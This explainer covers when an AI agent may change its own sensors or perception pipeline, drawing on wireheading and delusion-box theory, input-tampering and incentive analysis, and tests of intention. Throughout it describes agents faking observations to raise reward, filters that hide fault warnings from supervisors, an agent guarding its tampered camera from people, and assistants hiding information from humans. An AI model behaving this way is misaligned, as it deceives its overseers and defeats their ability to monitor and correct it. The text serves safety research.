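# When should an agent be allowed to modify its own sensors and perception pipeline?

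## Why an agent might change its own sensors, and how it can go wrong

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that runs programs and reads their output. Much of the theory of agents assumes that an agent uses its camera, the software that cleans up the pictures and the files that store old ones, but does not change them. Real agents can often wipe a lens, rewrite an image filter or delete a log, and the same access lets them alter their readings to make conditions look better than they are. Researchers in AI safety disagree about how to tell the good changes from the bad ones.

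### Agents, observations and rewards

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. At each time step, the world is in some state, which means everything about it that matters for what happens next. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation and a reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. An evaluator produces the reward, and it can be a formula (the reward function), a test program or a person.

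An agent might learn a lot from a better sensor if it sees only part of the state of the world, but it would learn nothing if it already sees the whole state. A chess program has full observation because the board shows it the entire state of the game. Most agents have only partial observation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. Sensor noise may corrupt even that view, and a picture of a door could come from many different spots, each of which calls for a different move. The agent's observation is o = O(w, ε), where w is the state of the world, ε is random noise, and O is the observation function, which determines the reading the sensors give in each state.

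An agent can rarely determine where it is from one sensor reading, so it keeps a belief state, an internal summary of what its past observations and actions imply about the world. Murphy divides each update of this summary into two steps. The agent first predicts the result of its action, then corrects that prediction using the new observation. If the observations are large, as images are, an encoder compresses them first. The agent therefore acts on the output of several processing steps, and a change to any of them can change what it does.

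Textbook models draw a clean line between the agent and its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. A robot has no such well-defined input and output channels, and it is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings, so it can modify itself just as it modifies them. Demski and Garrabrant ask how such an agent could be sure that it changes itself only in ways that help. Saying that a given part belongs to the agent settles little, because that can depend on how people formulate the problem. Jiang (2019) observes in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that people can count a pre-processing step as part of either the agent or its environment in the same problem.

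### The layers of the perception pipeline

The perception pipeline is everything between the world and the agent's decisions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how sensors collect raw data, which a series of components then processes into information about the robot and its surroundings. The pipeline can usefully be divided into four layers: physical sensors, filters, the predictive model, and logs or data. An agent has ordinary reasons to change each of them.

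Physical sensors can get knocked out of position. A robot arm guided by a camera needs to know where the camera is relative to the arm, and finding that position is called calibration. *Checkerboard No More* (2026) points out that a one-time calibration becomes invalid without notice when the camera moves, and presents a method that updates the estimate with every frame. In one test sequence the camera shifts by 24.3 cm. An arm that kept using the old calibration could miss its target by a similar distance.

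Filters are software that processes raw readings before anything interprets them, and some current models write their own. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, describes a Google model that writes and runs code to crop, rotate or annotate an image and then inspects the result. This approach raised quality by 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. The robot-controlling agent in *OpenRUA* (2026) also writes its own image-processing programs, without any prompting. Some turn raw images into views suited to the task, and others compute measurements from depth data.

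The predictive model turns observations into belief states and forecasts. An agent learns this model from limited experience, and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recommends that in many real-world settings the agent keep learning it after initial training. Agents also condense their logs, because storing every past observation takes a lot of time and space, as Murphy notes. *ToolSelf* (2026) describes a language-model agent that can reconfigure itself mid-task by calling a tool. Before the switch, the agent archives a summary of the stage it has just finished, and it decides what the summary leaves out.

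Engineers already treat some of these changes with caution. *CalibSwitch* (2026), which deals with robots that combine a camera with a laser scanner, separates recalibration into two operations. The first computes a candidate calibration from current readings, and the second decides whether the perception system should adopt it. An agent can be good at proposing changes to its own pipeline but bad at judging which ones to make.

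### One robot and four changes

Consider a robot whose designers want diamonds in a store room. At each step, a scoring program reads the robot's camera and gives the robot a reward of 1 if it detects a diamond in the picture, and 0 otherwise. The designers care about the room, but the program has access only to the picture. This is hard to avoid. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) argues that in the real world a reward always depends on some observation of the state, and that this observation can be corrupted. The robot can make four changes to its camera system.

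The simplest reason for an agent to change its own sensors is to restore their accuracy. If dust has settled on a robot's camera and a bump has turned it a few degrees, the robot can wipe the lens and recalibrate the camera so that each point in the picture again matches the right point in the room.

The store room is dark for part of the day, so the robot replaces its camera with an infrared one that works without light. It can now see the shelves in the dark. But glass looks like diamond in the infrared pictures, so the robot can no longer make the distinction its job depends on. The scoring program will then reward it for glass bottle stoppers.

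The robot tapes a photo of a diamond to the lens, so the scoring program detects a diamond at every step, whatever is in the room.

The alarm filter would be the easiest to miss in a code review. The robot rewrites its image code to remove noise, and most of what it removes is noise. But when the camera starts to fail, its electronics add a faint striped band to the picture as a warning, and the new code smooths that away too. The pictures look cleaner, and the reward may not change. If the logs store the filtered pictures, they contain no trace of the fault either.

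Here, an upgrade is a change that is legitimate under a given position. Tampering is a change after which the readings no longer track what they are meant to track, and what "meant to" means depends on the position. Hardly anyone would object to lens cleaning or defend the taped picture. The infrared swap and the alarm filter are harder to classify because each improves the readings in one respect and damages them in another.

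### The delusion box

The taped picture is an everyday version of a thought experiment from 2011. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked what very capable agents would do if they could edit their own inputs. They based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but if an agent this capable ends up fooling itself, the fault lies in its goal and not in a lack of intelligence.

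Ring and Orseau place an imagined device, the delusion box, between the agent and an inner environment that contains everything the agent would normally deal with. The box lets the agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Every action has two parts: an ordinary action for the inner environment and a small program, d, for the box. If the inner environment sends the observation oₑ, the agent receives o = d(oₑ). At first, d leaves observations unchanged. The agent does not initially know that the box exists and has to discover it by exploring.

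They compared four kinds of agent, which differ in what they value and how far ahead they look.

The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, which arrives as part of its observation. It programs the box to overwrite the reward with 1, the maximum. It can leave the rest of the observation alone, so it still sees the world accurately. The diamond robot's reward comes from the picture itself, so it has to give up an accurate picture to get the reward. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard calls the reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour a precise analogy to wireheading, a term that goes back to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their own brains.

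The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show, once, that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves the value of getting there. It uses the box when forging that evidence is quicker than reaching the goal. If a convincing forgery takes 3 steps and the honest route takes 8, the agent should prefer the box whenever it thinks the forgery has more than a 1 in 32 chance of working (2³⁻⁸, or about 3%).

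The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent has the box feed it a predictable sequence instead, and it never makes another mistake. Like the goal-seeker, it stops observing the real world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box. It starts with a large set of possible environments, each with a prior probability, and each observation eliminates the environments that would have produced a different one. The agent tries to make the total probability of the remaining environments as small as possible by some distant future step. Once it knows that its world contains a box, the box's output can't help it eliminate more, because the agent wrote that output itself and would see the same sequence in every world with a box. To eliminate more environments, it has to observe the inner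 environment, which the box would block from view.

Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", so it might still try the box occasionally. Their argument covers only a version of the agent that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as statements supported by arguments, and give proofs only where they can.

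The knowledge-seeker is vulnerable as well. The 2011 version picks actions that make its inputs as unpredictable as possible, and random static is very unpredictable. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the argument holds only if the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), ordinary noise also distracts this version, later called the entropy-seeking agent, from working out which environment it is in. *AIXIjs* (2017) shows this in a simulated grid world, where two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched a tile next to the starting position that emitted random readings. A later design, from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), does not count noise as information. In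 the same simulation, it ignored the tile and explored normally.

### When the box beats honest work

Most agents that people build seek reward, so the reinforcement-learning case matters most in practice. Hibbard restates the argument using two quantities to work out how confident such an agent must be that the box exists before going for it. P is the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r is the average reward it expects from honest work in a world that has a box. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

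An agent that tries the box gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so trying the box is worth at least P.

If the agent works honestly and the box exists, it gets r. If there is no box, it gets at most 1. So not using the box is worth at most rP + (1 − P).

The box is therefore certain to win once

P > rP + (1 − P),

which rearranges to P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

If a diamond is in view on six steps out of ten, the diamond robot's honest work earns 0.6 on average, and the threshold for P is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.75, putting a photo on the lens is worth at least 0.75, while honest work is worth at most 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

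The robot switches to the photo by P = 0.71 at the latest, since both bounds favour honesty. If honest work also earned only 0.6 in worlds without a box, it would switch at P = 0.6. Making the robot better at its job raises the threshold, but only to about 0.91 at r = 0.9, and the threshold stays below 1 for any r below 1. Hibbard notes that an agent can push P arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring, so one that explores well enough will pass any such threshold. He adds that the argument isn't specific to AIXI, because it works for any way of assigning probabilities to histories.

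*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a recent version without the uncertainty. It assumes that one action, available in every state, controls the observation channel and yields an observed reward of 1, while every action that does the task averages at most some value below 1. The optimal policy then takes the first action in every state. However, many agents have no such action available or never find it, and whether real learners do has to be tested by experiment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested testing this by attaching delusion boxes to standard reinforcement learning environments or, better, by simulating physics richly enough that an agent could bend the light around itself.

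Ring and Orseau give a reason to think that an agent that has found the box could be harmful, not just useless. In the second half of their paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent with a box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Its reward is 1 as long as it stays intact and can program the box, and it has nothing else to gain. By the same reasoning, a robot with a photo on its lens has a reason to keep people away from the lens.

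### Repair and self-deception can look the same

One response is to forbid the agent to alter its sensors or any other part of its perception pipeline. This would stop it from taping a picture over its camera, but also from wiping dust off the lens. A robot that isn't allowed to recalibrate after a bump will keep misjudging where things are until a person recalibrates it.

A narrower ban, on replacing readings with made-up ones, could also block sensible repairs. In 2022 a navigation sensor failed on Ingenuity, NASA's small helicopter on Mars. The sensor, an inclinometer, measured the direction of gravity before take-off, and the flight software could not start properly without it. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* describes the patch that engineers sent up, which intercepts the dead inclinometer's garbage packets and replaces them with packets built from another sensor's data, so the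 navigation algorithms receive the same kind of input as before. The patch has the form of a delusion box, since it sits between the sensor and the decision-maker and replaces the sensor's output. It was a sensible repair because the substitutes carried real information about which way was down, although NASA expected them to be somewhat less accurate than the original readings.

Hibbard would leave the box in place and change the agent's goals, defining them over its model of the world instead of its observations. Without a remedy like this, the designer of a reward-seeking agent has two bad options. Banning all changes to the pipeline would stop the agent from taping the photo over its lens, but it would also rule out repairs like Ingenuity's. Allowing all changes would let the agent tape up the photo as soon as P exceeds 1/(2 − r).

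## Judging a change by what the agent stands to gain from it

A designer could sort sensor changes by how they raise the agent's reward. A robot that wipes its lens earns more reward because it finds more diamonds, while one that tapes a photo over the lens earns more because of the photo. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) builds a formal account around this kind of difference and examines when an agent has an instrumental goal to interfere with the process that rewards it. An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about because it leads to more reward.

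An agent could rewrite its reward function, as the diamond robot would if it edited the scoring program. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program alone and changes the information the program receives. In one hypothetical example from the paper, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

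Everitt and colleagues draw each situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards, and circles for anything else that can vary, such as the contents of the store room. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it makes that decision, and it can't base the decision on anything else.

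In the simplest diagram of the diamond robot, solid arrows run from its action to the room, from the room to the picture, and from the picture to the reward. A dotted arrow runs from the picture to the robot's next action.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. On the diagram, arrows must lead from a decision, through the event, to a reward. If no arrows lead from the floor to the reward, the robot has no instrumental goal to scuff the floor, however often it does so while driving around.

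Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact definition of this idea, which they call an instrumental control incentive. Take an agent that follows an optimal policy. Change one variable, X, to the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision d, and leave the agent's decision as it was everywhere else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some such change alters the expected reward:

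E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where U is the total reward and X_d is the value of X under decision d. Suppose the diamond robot's best policy is to tape up the photo, which earns 1 per step. If the picture alone went back to what an honest robot's camera would show, the reward would fall to 0.6, so the robot has a control incentive on the picture.

They also prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when it contains a path from the decision through X to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one is present, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another, not that it does. For example, a scoring program that ignored the picture and always gave a reward of 0.5 would fit the same diagram as the real one.

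This is still useful to designers, because they can remove a path that creates an incentive. *Agent Incentives* describes a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its posts can change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate the user. Designers can instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the system no longer has a reason to change them.

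*MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to a training method in which the agent optimises only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the current step. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while an agent trained this way has one only on the current state, reward and approval. A diamond robot trained with this method would have no reason to fetch a photo now to tape up ten steps later, unless the overseer approved of the fetching. It could still have a reason to tape up a photo it was already holding.

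### The observation function and its intended range

Most diagrams of agents take the camera for granted. Everitt and colleagues add a variable for the observation function, so that the agent's actions can change it. The reading becomes

o = O(s; θ),

where s is the state of the world and θ is the current setting of the observation function. Wiping the lens, swapping the camera and rewriting a filter all change θ.

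The new variable creates a path from action to observation function to observation to reward, so a standard reinforcement learner may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its input. But wiping the lens affects reward through the same path, so the path's presence isn't enough to distinguish an upgrade from tampering. Everitt and colleagues distinguish them by what the designers expected.

A reward function relies on an assumed relationship between its observations and the features of the world that matter to the task. The designers expect this relationship to vary a little. For instance, if the robot and the scoring program share a camera, the relationship changes whenever the robot turns its head, and that is acceptable. The agent tampers with its input when it pushes the relationship outside the intended range of variation.

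It matters that the definition mentions features relevant to the task. Putting a photo in front of a camera changes the camera's relationship to the diamonds, but not to the full state of the world, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues define this relationship, somewhat loosely, in terms of an intervention, as how the reading would have changed if someone had changed the feature a moment earlier. If someone puts a diamond on a shelf, a robot that has turned its head away will see it when it looks back, but a robot with a photo over its lens won't see it wherever it looks.

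### Counting fake diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area. In the version with input tampering, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function has the same view. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest observation of the goal area.

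Two tiles corrupt the agent's observations. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to a tile in the agent's view, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to its lens. If it tries to add a fifth fake, they all vanish.

The grid contains one real diamond. An honest agent takes one step up, walks right until the diamond is in the goal area, and stops. It then earns 1 per step. A dishonest agent collects four fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. If the goal area fills its view, it earns 4 per step without delivering anything.

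The honest route starts earning reward sooner, so which route earns more depends on the length of the episode. Suppose the honest route takes 3 steps, while collecting the fakes and reaching the goal area takes 15. Over T steps, the honest route earns T − 3 and faking earns 4(T − 15), so faking earns more in any episode longer than 19 steps. Over 100 steps, faking earns 340 and the honest route earns 97.

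A reward function with access to the agent's whole history of actions and observations could avoid this problem by rewarding the agent only if it had done the task honestly. Everitt and colleagues prove only that such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, and they say it would rarely be useful. A designer who can specify the right policy could simply program it. They also discuss rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs about the world, an idea they take from Hibbard.

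### Who sets the intended range

The intended range comes from the designers, not from the diagram, and they may never have thought about the change in question. The diamond robot's designers surely expected it to turn its head, but they may have no view about infrared cameras.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this dependence for tampering with the reward function. They say that nobody can identify such tampering from a standard model of the agent and its environment. Someone first has to decide which part of the environment counts as the reward function and list the conditions that the user expects to hold. Input tampering needs the same kind of judgement. If the range is narrow, such as "the camera as we installed it, pointing anywhere", the robot could never get a better camera. If the range is wide enough to admit new cameras, the designers have to state which distinctions the new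 pictures must preserve, and they would have to remember to include glass.

The range also has to cover missing readings. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) borrows the concept of input tampering for a small formal model of an agent trained to care, and tests both a falsified report and a hidden observation. The taped picture falsifies a report, and the alarm filter hides an observation. If the designer thinks only about false diamonds, the range will not cover the filter.

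The designers also have to draw the diagram correctly. If they leave out an arrow because they don't realise that the robot's arm can reach the ceiling camera, the diagram will wrongly rule out tampering with that camera. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, list this among the method's limits. They add that the diagrams poorly handle cases where one event determines which arrows exist later. Installing a second camera is such an event, so the diagrams are inconvenient for some of the most useful upgrades.

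### When better information is the only motive

One of Everitt and colleagues' results applies directly to upgrades. They conclude that if a reading can affect reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the reading is to make it more informative about something else.

To see why, suppose the designers score the diamond robot with a ceiling camera that the robot can't reach. A diamond is on one of two shelves, with equal probability, and the robot has time to search only one. It earns 1 if it brings the diamond back and 0 otherwise. With a dirty lens, the robot can only guess, so it earns 0.5 on average. If a clean lens lets it pick the right shelf nine times out of ten, it earns 0.9 on average. If it puts a photo over its own lens, it can again only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. The photo might lead it to search the left shelf, but it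 could have done that anyway. A false reading gives the robot no new options and takes away the information it needs to choose among the ones it has.

The result goes back to Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, who illustrate it with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The system's objective is the person's fitness. The right recommendation depends on physical activity, which the system can't measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. Making the person more active would improve fitness directly. Upgrading the tracker's firmware would help only by making the step count more accurate, which would allow a better recommendation. If the system also receives an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone, improving that estimate has no benefit, because it can't add any information to the step count.

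They also compare two kinds of control over the step count. Fixing the count at a number, say 10,000, is worth nothing to the system. Changing how the tracker produces the count can be worth something, because the new counts may follow the person's activity more closely. Similarly, if only the diamond robot uses its camera, the photo is worth nothing to it, but the lens cloth can be worth something.

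The 2019 proof covers agents that make a single decision, while the 2021 paper applies the result to agents that act many times. *Agent Incentives* points out that one decision can represent the choice of a whole policy, which covers many practical cases. But a robot that upgrades its camera today and uses it tomorrow makes two decisions, and the interesting question is how the first affects the second. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extended the test for valuable information to several decisions, but left control incentives to future work.

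### One camera or two

The result does not apply to the original diamond robot, because the scoring program reads the robot's own camera. The picture affects the reward directly, through the scoring program, and indirectly, through what the robot does next. So the robot can gain by making the picture more informative or by making it look good to the scoring program.

Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent has less incentive to tamper with its observations when the reward function uses the same ones, since the agent may need the information it would destroy. This restraint disappears if the two use different observations. Suppose the diamond robot needs its camera to find its charger, and its battery lasts 100 steps without charging. Over 1,000 steps, the robot earns 100 if it puts a photo on the shared lens and 600 if it works honestly at 0.6 per step. If the scoring program has its own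 camera within the robot's reach, the robot can cover that one with the photo, keep its own clear, and earn 1,000.

Separate cameras therefore make matters worse if the robot can reach the evaluator's camera and better if it can't. When it can't, the robot has no reason to falsify its own pictures and good reason to improve them. At least as far as the robot's motives are concerned, the designers could then let it change its own camera without specifying an intended range for that camera.

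*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) extends causal influence diagrams to include what the developers can and can't observe. In one of its examples, a weather agent answers questions using reports from one station, and learns during deployment that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If the evaluator checks the agent's answers against a different station, a capable agent stops repeating "no wind" and works out the likely wind from its other measurements. If the evaluator used the jammed gauge too, the agent would get more reward by continuing to report no wind.

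### What the agent intends

A change can serve both motives. The infrared camera helps the diamond robot find real diamonds in the dark, and also earns it reward for glass bottle stoppers. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues accept that an agent can want to influence the same variable for information and for direct control. The diagram shows that both routes exist, but not which one led the agent to act.

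In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test for what an agent intends. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start it if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

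The formal version compares the agent's policy, π, with an alternative, π′. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it],

and if no smaller set of outcomes would do. The same condition applies to the circumstances in which the agent intends them. Take the taped picture, which earns 1 per step against 0.6 for honest work. If the scoring program were sure to detect a diamond on the four steps out of ten when the honest robot has none in view, honest work would earn 1 as well. So the robot intends the detection on those four steps. It doesn't intend it on the other six, when it would have happened anyway. Nor does it intend to stop its supervisors from seeing the room: if their view were blocked in any case, honest work would still earn only 0.6.

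Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step with its ordinary camera. The infrared camera would add 0.2 from real diamonds in the dark and 0.1 from glass, and the swap would subtract 0.05, for a total of 0.85. If the robot were guaranteed the extra diamond reward without swapping, it would get 0.8. If it were guaranteed only the glass reward, it would get 0.7. It would still swap in either case, and would leave the camera alone only if both rewards were guaranteed, which would give it 0.9. The robot therefore intends both, and the definition can't settle whether the designers should allow the swap.

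The definition has a more awkward consequence for lens cleaning. A reward-seeking robot that shares a camera with the scoring program wipes the lens so that the program will detect more diamonds. If those detections were guaranteed even through a dirty lens, the robot would have no reason to wipe it. Its ultimate motive is the same as when it tapes up the photo. The two changes differ in whether they stay within the intended range, so for this robot the definition distinguishes them mainly by the designers' expectations, and motive adds very little.

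Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward, the same criterion that applies to instrumental control incentives. They also correct an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent could intend outcomes it couldn't influence. If the diamond robot's camera froze by accident on a picture of a diamond, the robot would benefit, but under the new definition it would not have intended the frozen picture.

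Other researchers define intention differently, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports no consensus among them. They disagree even about which systems can have intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that an agent can intend something without planning. One legal definition requires only that an agent desires an outcome, believes that an action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A robot that had learned by trial and error to cover its lens with a photo, without any model of what the photo did, might meet this definition, although the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

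### Testing for motives

Engineers can't usually look up an agent's reasons, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent trained with the coin always at the far end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A second agent, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

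The same test would work on the diamond robot. An experimenter could set the scoring program to return 1 whatever the picture shows, make sure the robot has learned this, and watch whether it still wipes its lens. If it stops, it was wiping the lens for the score; otherwise it has some other reason, perhaps that it needs to see where it is going.

The test can give misleading results with language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. The test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, but the extra sentence more likely revealed what the text was for. Telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed also gives it new information, and it may respond to that information rather than to the guarantee.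 *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the broader problem that researchers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, so the same behaviour fits several accounts of its intentions. According to the paper, models that take actions, such as coding agents, should be easier cases because their actions can contradict their statements.

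Training may not make an agent report its reasons honestly. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would judge to be true can score as well as one that reports what it believes. The two may give different answers only later, on questions the evaluators would get wrong. If a robot says it rewrote a filter to reduce noise, it may be telling the truth, or it may have learned that engineers approve of that explanation.

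Some agents may not have incentives of this kind. *Artificial Id* (2026) studies a controller that receives no reward and adapts because some lineages of behaviour persist while others die out. The paper leaves open whether an analysis in terms of causes and incentives applies to such systems. The main risk it identifies is that an outside attacker who corrupts the observations can change which behaviour survives, even if the agent has no motive to tamper.

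### Harmless motives and harmful changes

Even a reliable reading of the agent's motives would not be enough, because an agent with a harmless motive can still damage its sensors. Instrumental control incentives exclude side effects by design. *Agent Incentives* notes that every optimal policy might affect a variable in the same way even though the agent has no incentive to control it. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), which develops a logic of intention, likewise allows an agent to intend something without intending the side effects it foresees. This matches how people usually talk about intention, but it is a poor basis for a safety rule, because a supervisor who loses a warning light is no better off if the agent removed it without meaning to.

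*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) looks for intent in the design of a system rather than in a single act. An outcome counts as intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is because that structure causes the outcome. This test would catch a filter that someone had built to hide faults, but not one that hides them by accident.

An agent that seeks better information can also cause harm. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could forcefully interrogate its user to learn more about their preferences. Similarly, a diamond robot could knock down a wall to get a clearer view. The result about informative readings covers what the agent seeks from its sensors, but not what it might do to get that information.

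An agent can have an entirely benevolent motive for interfering with observations. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an AI assistant that has exactly the same goals as the human it helps. Each sees only part of the world, and the assistant's actions can affect what the human sees. An action interferes with observations if it gives the human a less informative signal than an otherwise equivalent action would. They prove that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere, even when the human also acts optimally.

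The assistant may interfere with what the human sees because it knows something the human doesn't. Suppose the diamond robot has felt that one shelf is about to collapse, but has no way to send a message. It could cut the video feed from that shelf, and a supervisor who knew the robot's habits would understand the blank screen as a warning, which matters more than the lost view. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, although with more uncertainty. They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, if we judge the assistant's policy as a whole instead of its separate actions. But that solution may require the human to communicate through conventions that real people wouldn't use.

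They find two further reasons for the assistant to interfere. If the human picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant may hide information to learn the human's preferences from that choice. This reason goes away if the human can tell the assistant those preferences directly. The assistant may also hide information to make a decision easier if the human makes more mistakes when given complete information. Many supervisors would object to that, even if it led them to better decisions. In their experimental model, interference conveys the assistant's private information but destroys other useful information, and assistants with more private information have a stronger incentive to interfere.

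The case for letting an agent change its own camera freely when it can't reach the evaluator's camera assumes that nobody else depends on the agent's readings. If a supervisor also watches the feed, a change that helps the agent can leave the supervisor with less information.

### The verdict on the four cases

Cleaning the lens is an upgrade on this account because it returns the camera to the state its designers intended. The robot's motive is less reassuring than it looks, since if the camera it sees through is also used to score it, it cleans the lens to raise its score. It would clean its own lens only to see better if the scoring camera were separate and out of its reach.

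Taping the picture over the camera is tampering because it breaks the link between the diamonds and the reading, and the robot gains through the reading itself. If the evaluator had a separate camera that the robot couldn't reach, the robot would have no reason to cover its own.

Whether the infrared swap is tampering or an upgrade depends on whether the scoring program or only the robot uses the camera. Replacing a diamond on the shelf with a glass stopper changes the old camera's picture but barely changes the new one's. If the scoring program uses that picture, the swap takes the observation function outside any range that includes telling diamonds from glass, and the robot gains from the confusion. The swap is then tampering, even though the robot also sees better at night. If only the robot uses the camera, and the evaluator can tell glass from diamond, the robot gains nothing from stoppers.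 It would then make the swap only if seeing in the dark were more useful to it than telling the two apart, so the swap would be an upgrade.

This test would allow the alarm filter. The robot gains from cleaner pictures and, as long as losing the stripes doesn't affect its score, has no motive to remove them, so their loss is a side effect. The intended range doesn't clearly exclude the filter either, because Everitt and colleagues define it by the features that matter to the task, and the stripes show the state of the camera rather than of the diamonds. To rule it out, the designers would have to list camera faults among those features in advance. A robot that used the camera only to guide its own actions would have some reason to keep the stripes if it knew they meant the picture was unreliable.

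## Giving the agent goals about the world and letting it choose its sensors

A reward-seeking robot wipes its lens or tapes up a photo of a diamond because both raise its score. Designers could instead try to build a robot whose goal is to put diamonds in the store room. A photo doesn't help this robot reach its goal, and it has good reason to keep its camera accurate because it can't fetch diamonds it can't find. On this view, the robot needs no separate permission to change its sensors, since a bad camera hurts its goal as much as its designers' and it will often know better than they do what the camera misses.

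*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares the choice to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reward-seeking agent would enter the machine, while an agent with goals about the world would stay out.

### Goals defined over a model

Hibbard designs such an agent to first infer a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. The agent then computes its utility, a number for how well things are going by its own goals, from that model rather than directly from its observations. Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how the dogs are, not whether he can see them. The false images in a film change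 his ideas about a make-believe world, but not about the dogs.

In the formal version, the agent considers programs that could have produced its history h of actions and observations. It adopts the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q),

which favours short programs that fit the history well. The program has internal states that the agent may never see directly, such as what is on each shelf. The utility of the history is

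u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z),

an average over the possible sequences of internal states, z, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the diamond robot's utility is the number of diamonds in the room, and it is 90% sure that there are three and 10% sure that there are two. Then u(h) = 2.9. Taping up the photo doesn't raise this number, because the history includes the taping, and the robot's model predicts the same picture whatever is in the room.

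This works only if the history includes the agent's actions. A robot that relied on pictures alone might mistake the photo for a shelf, and so might one that had deleted the record of taping up the photo from its logs.

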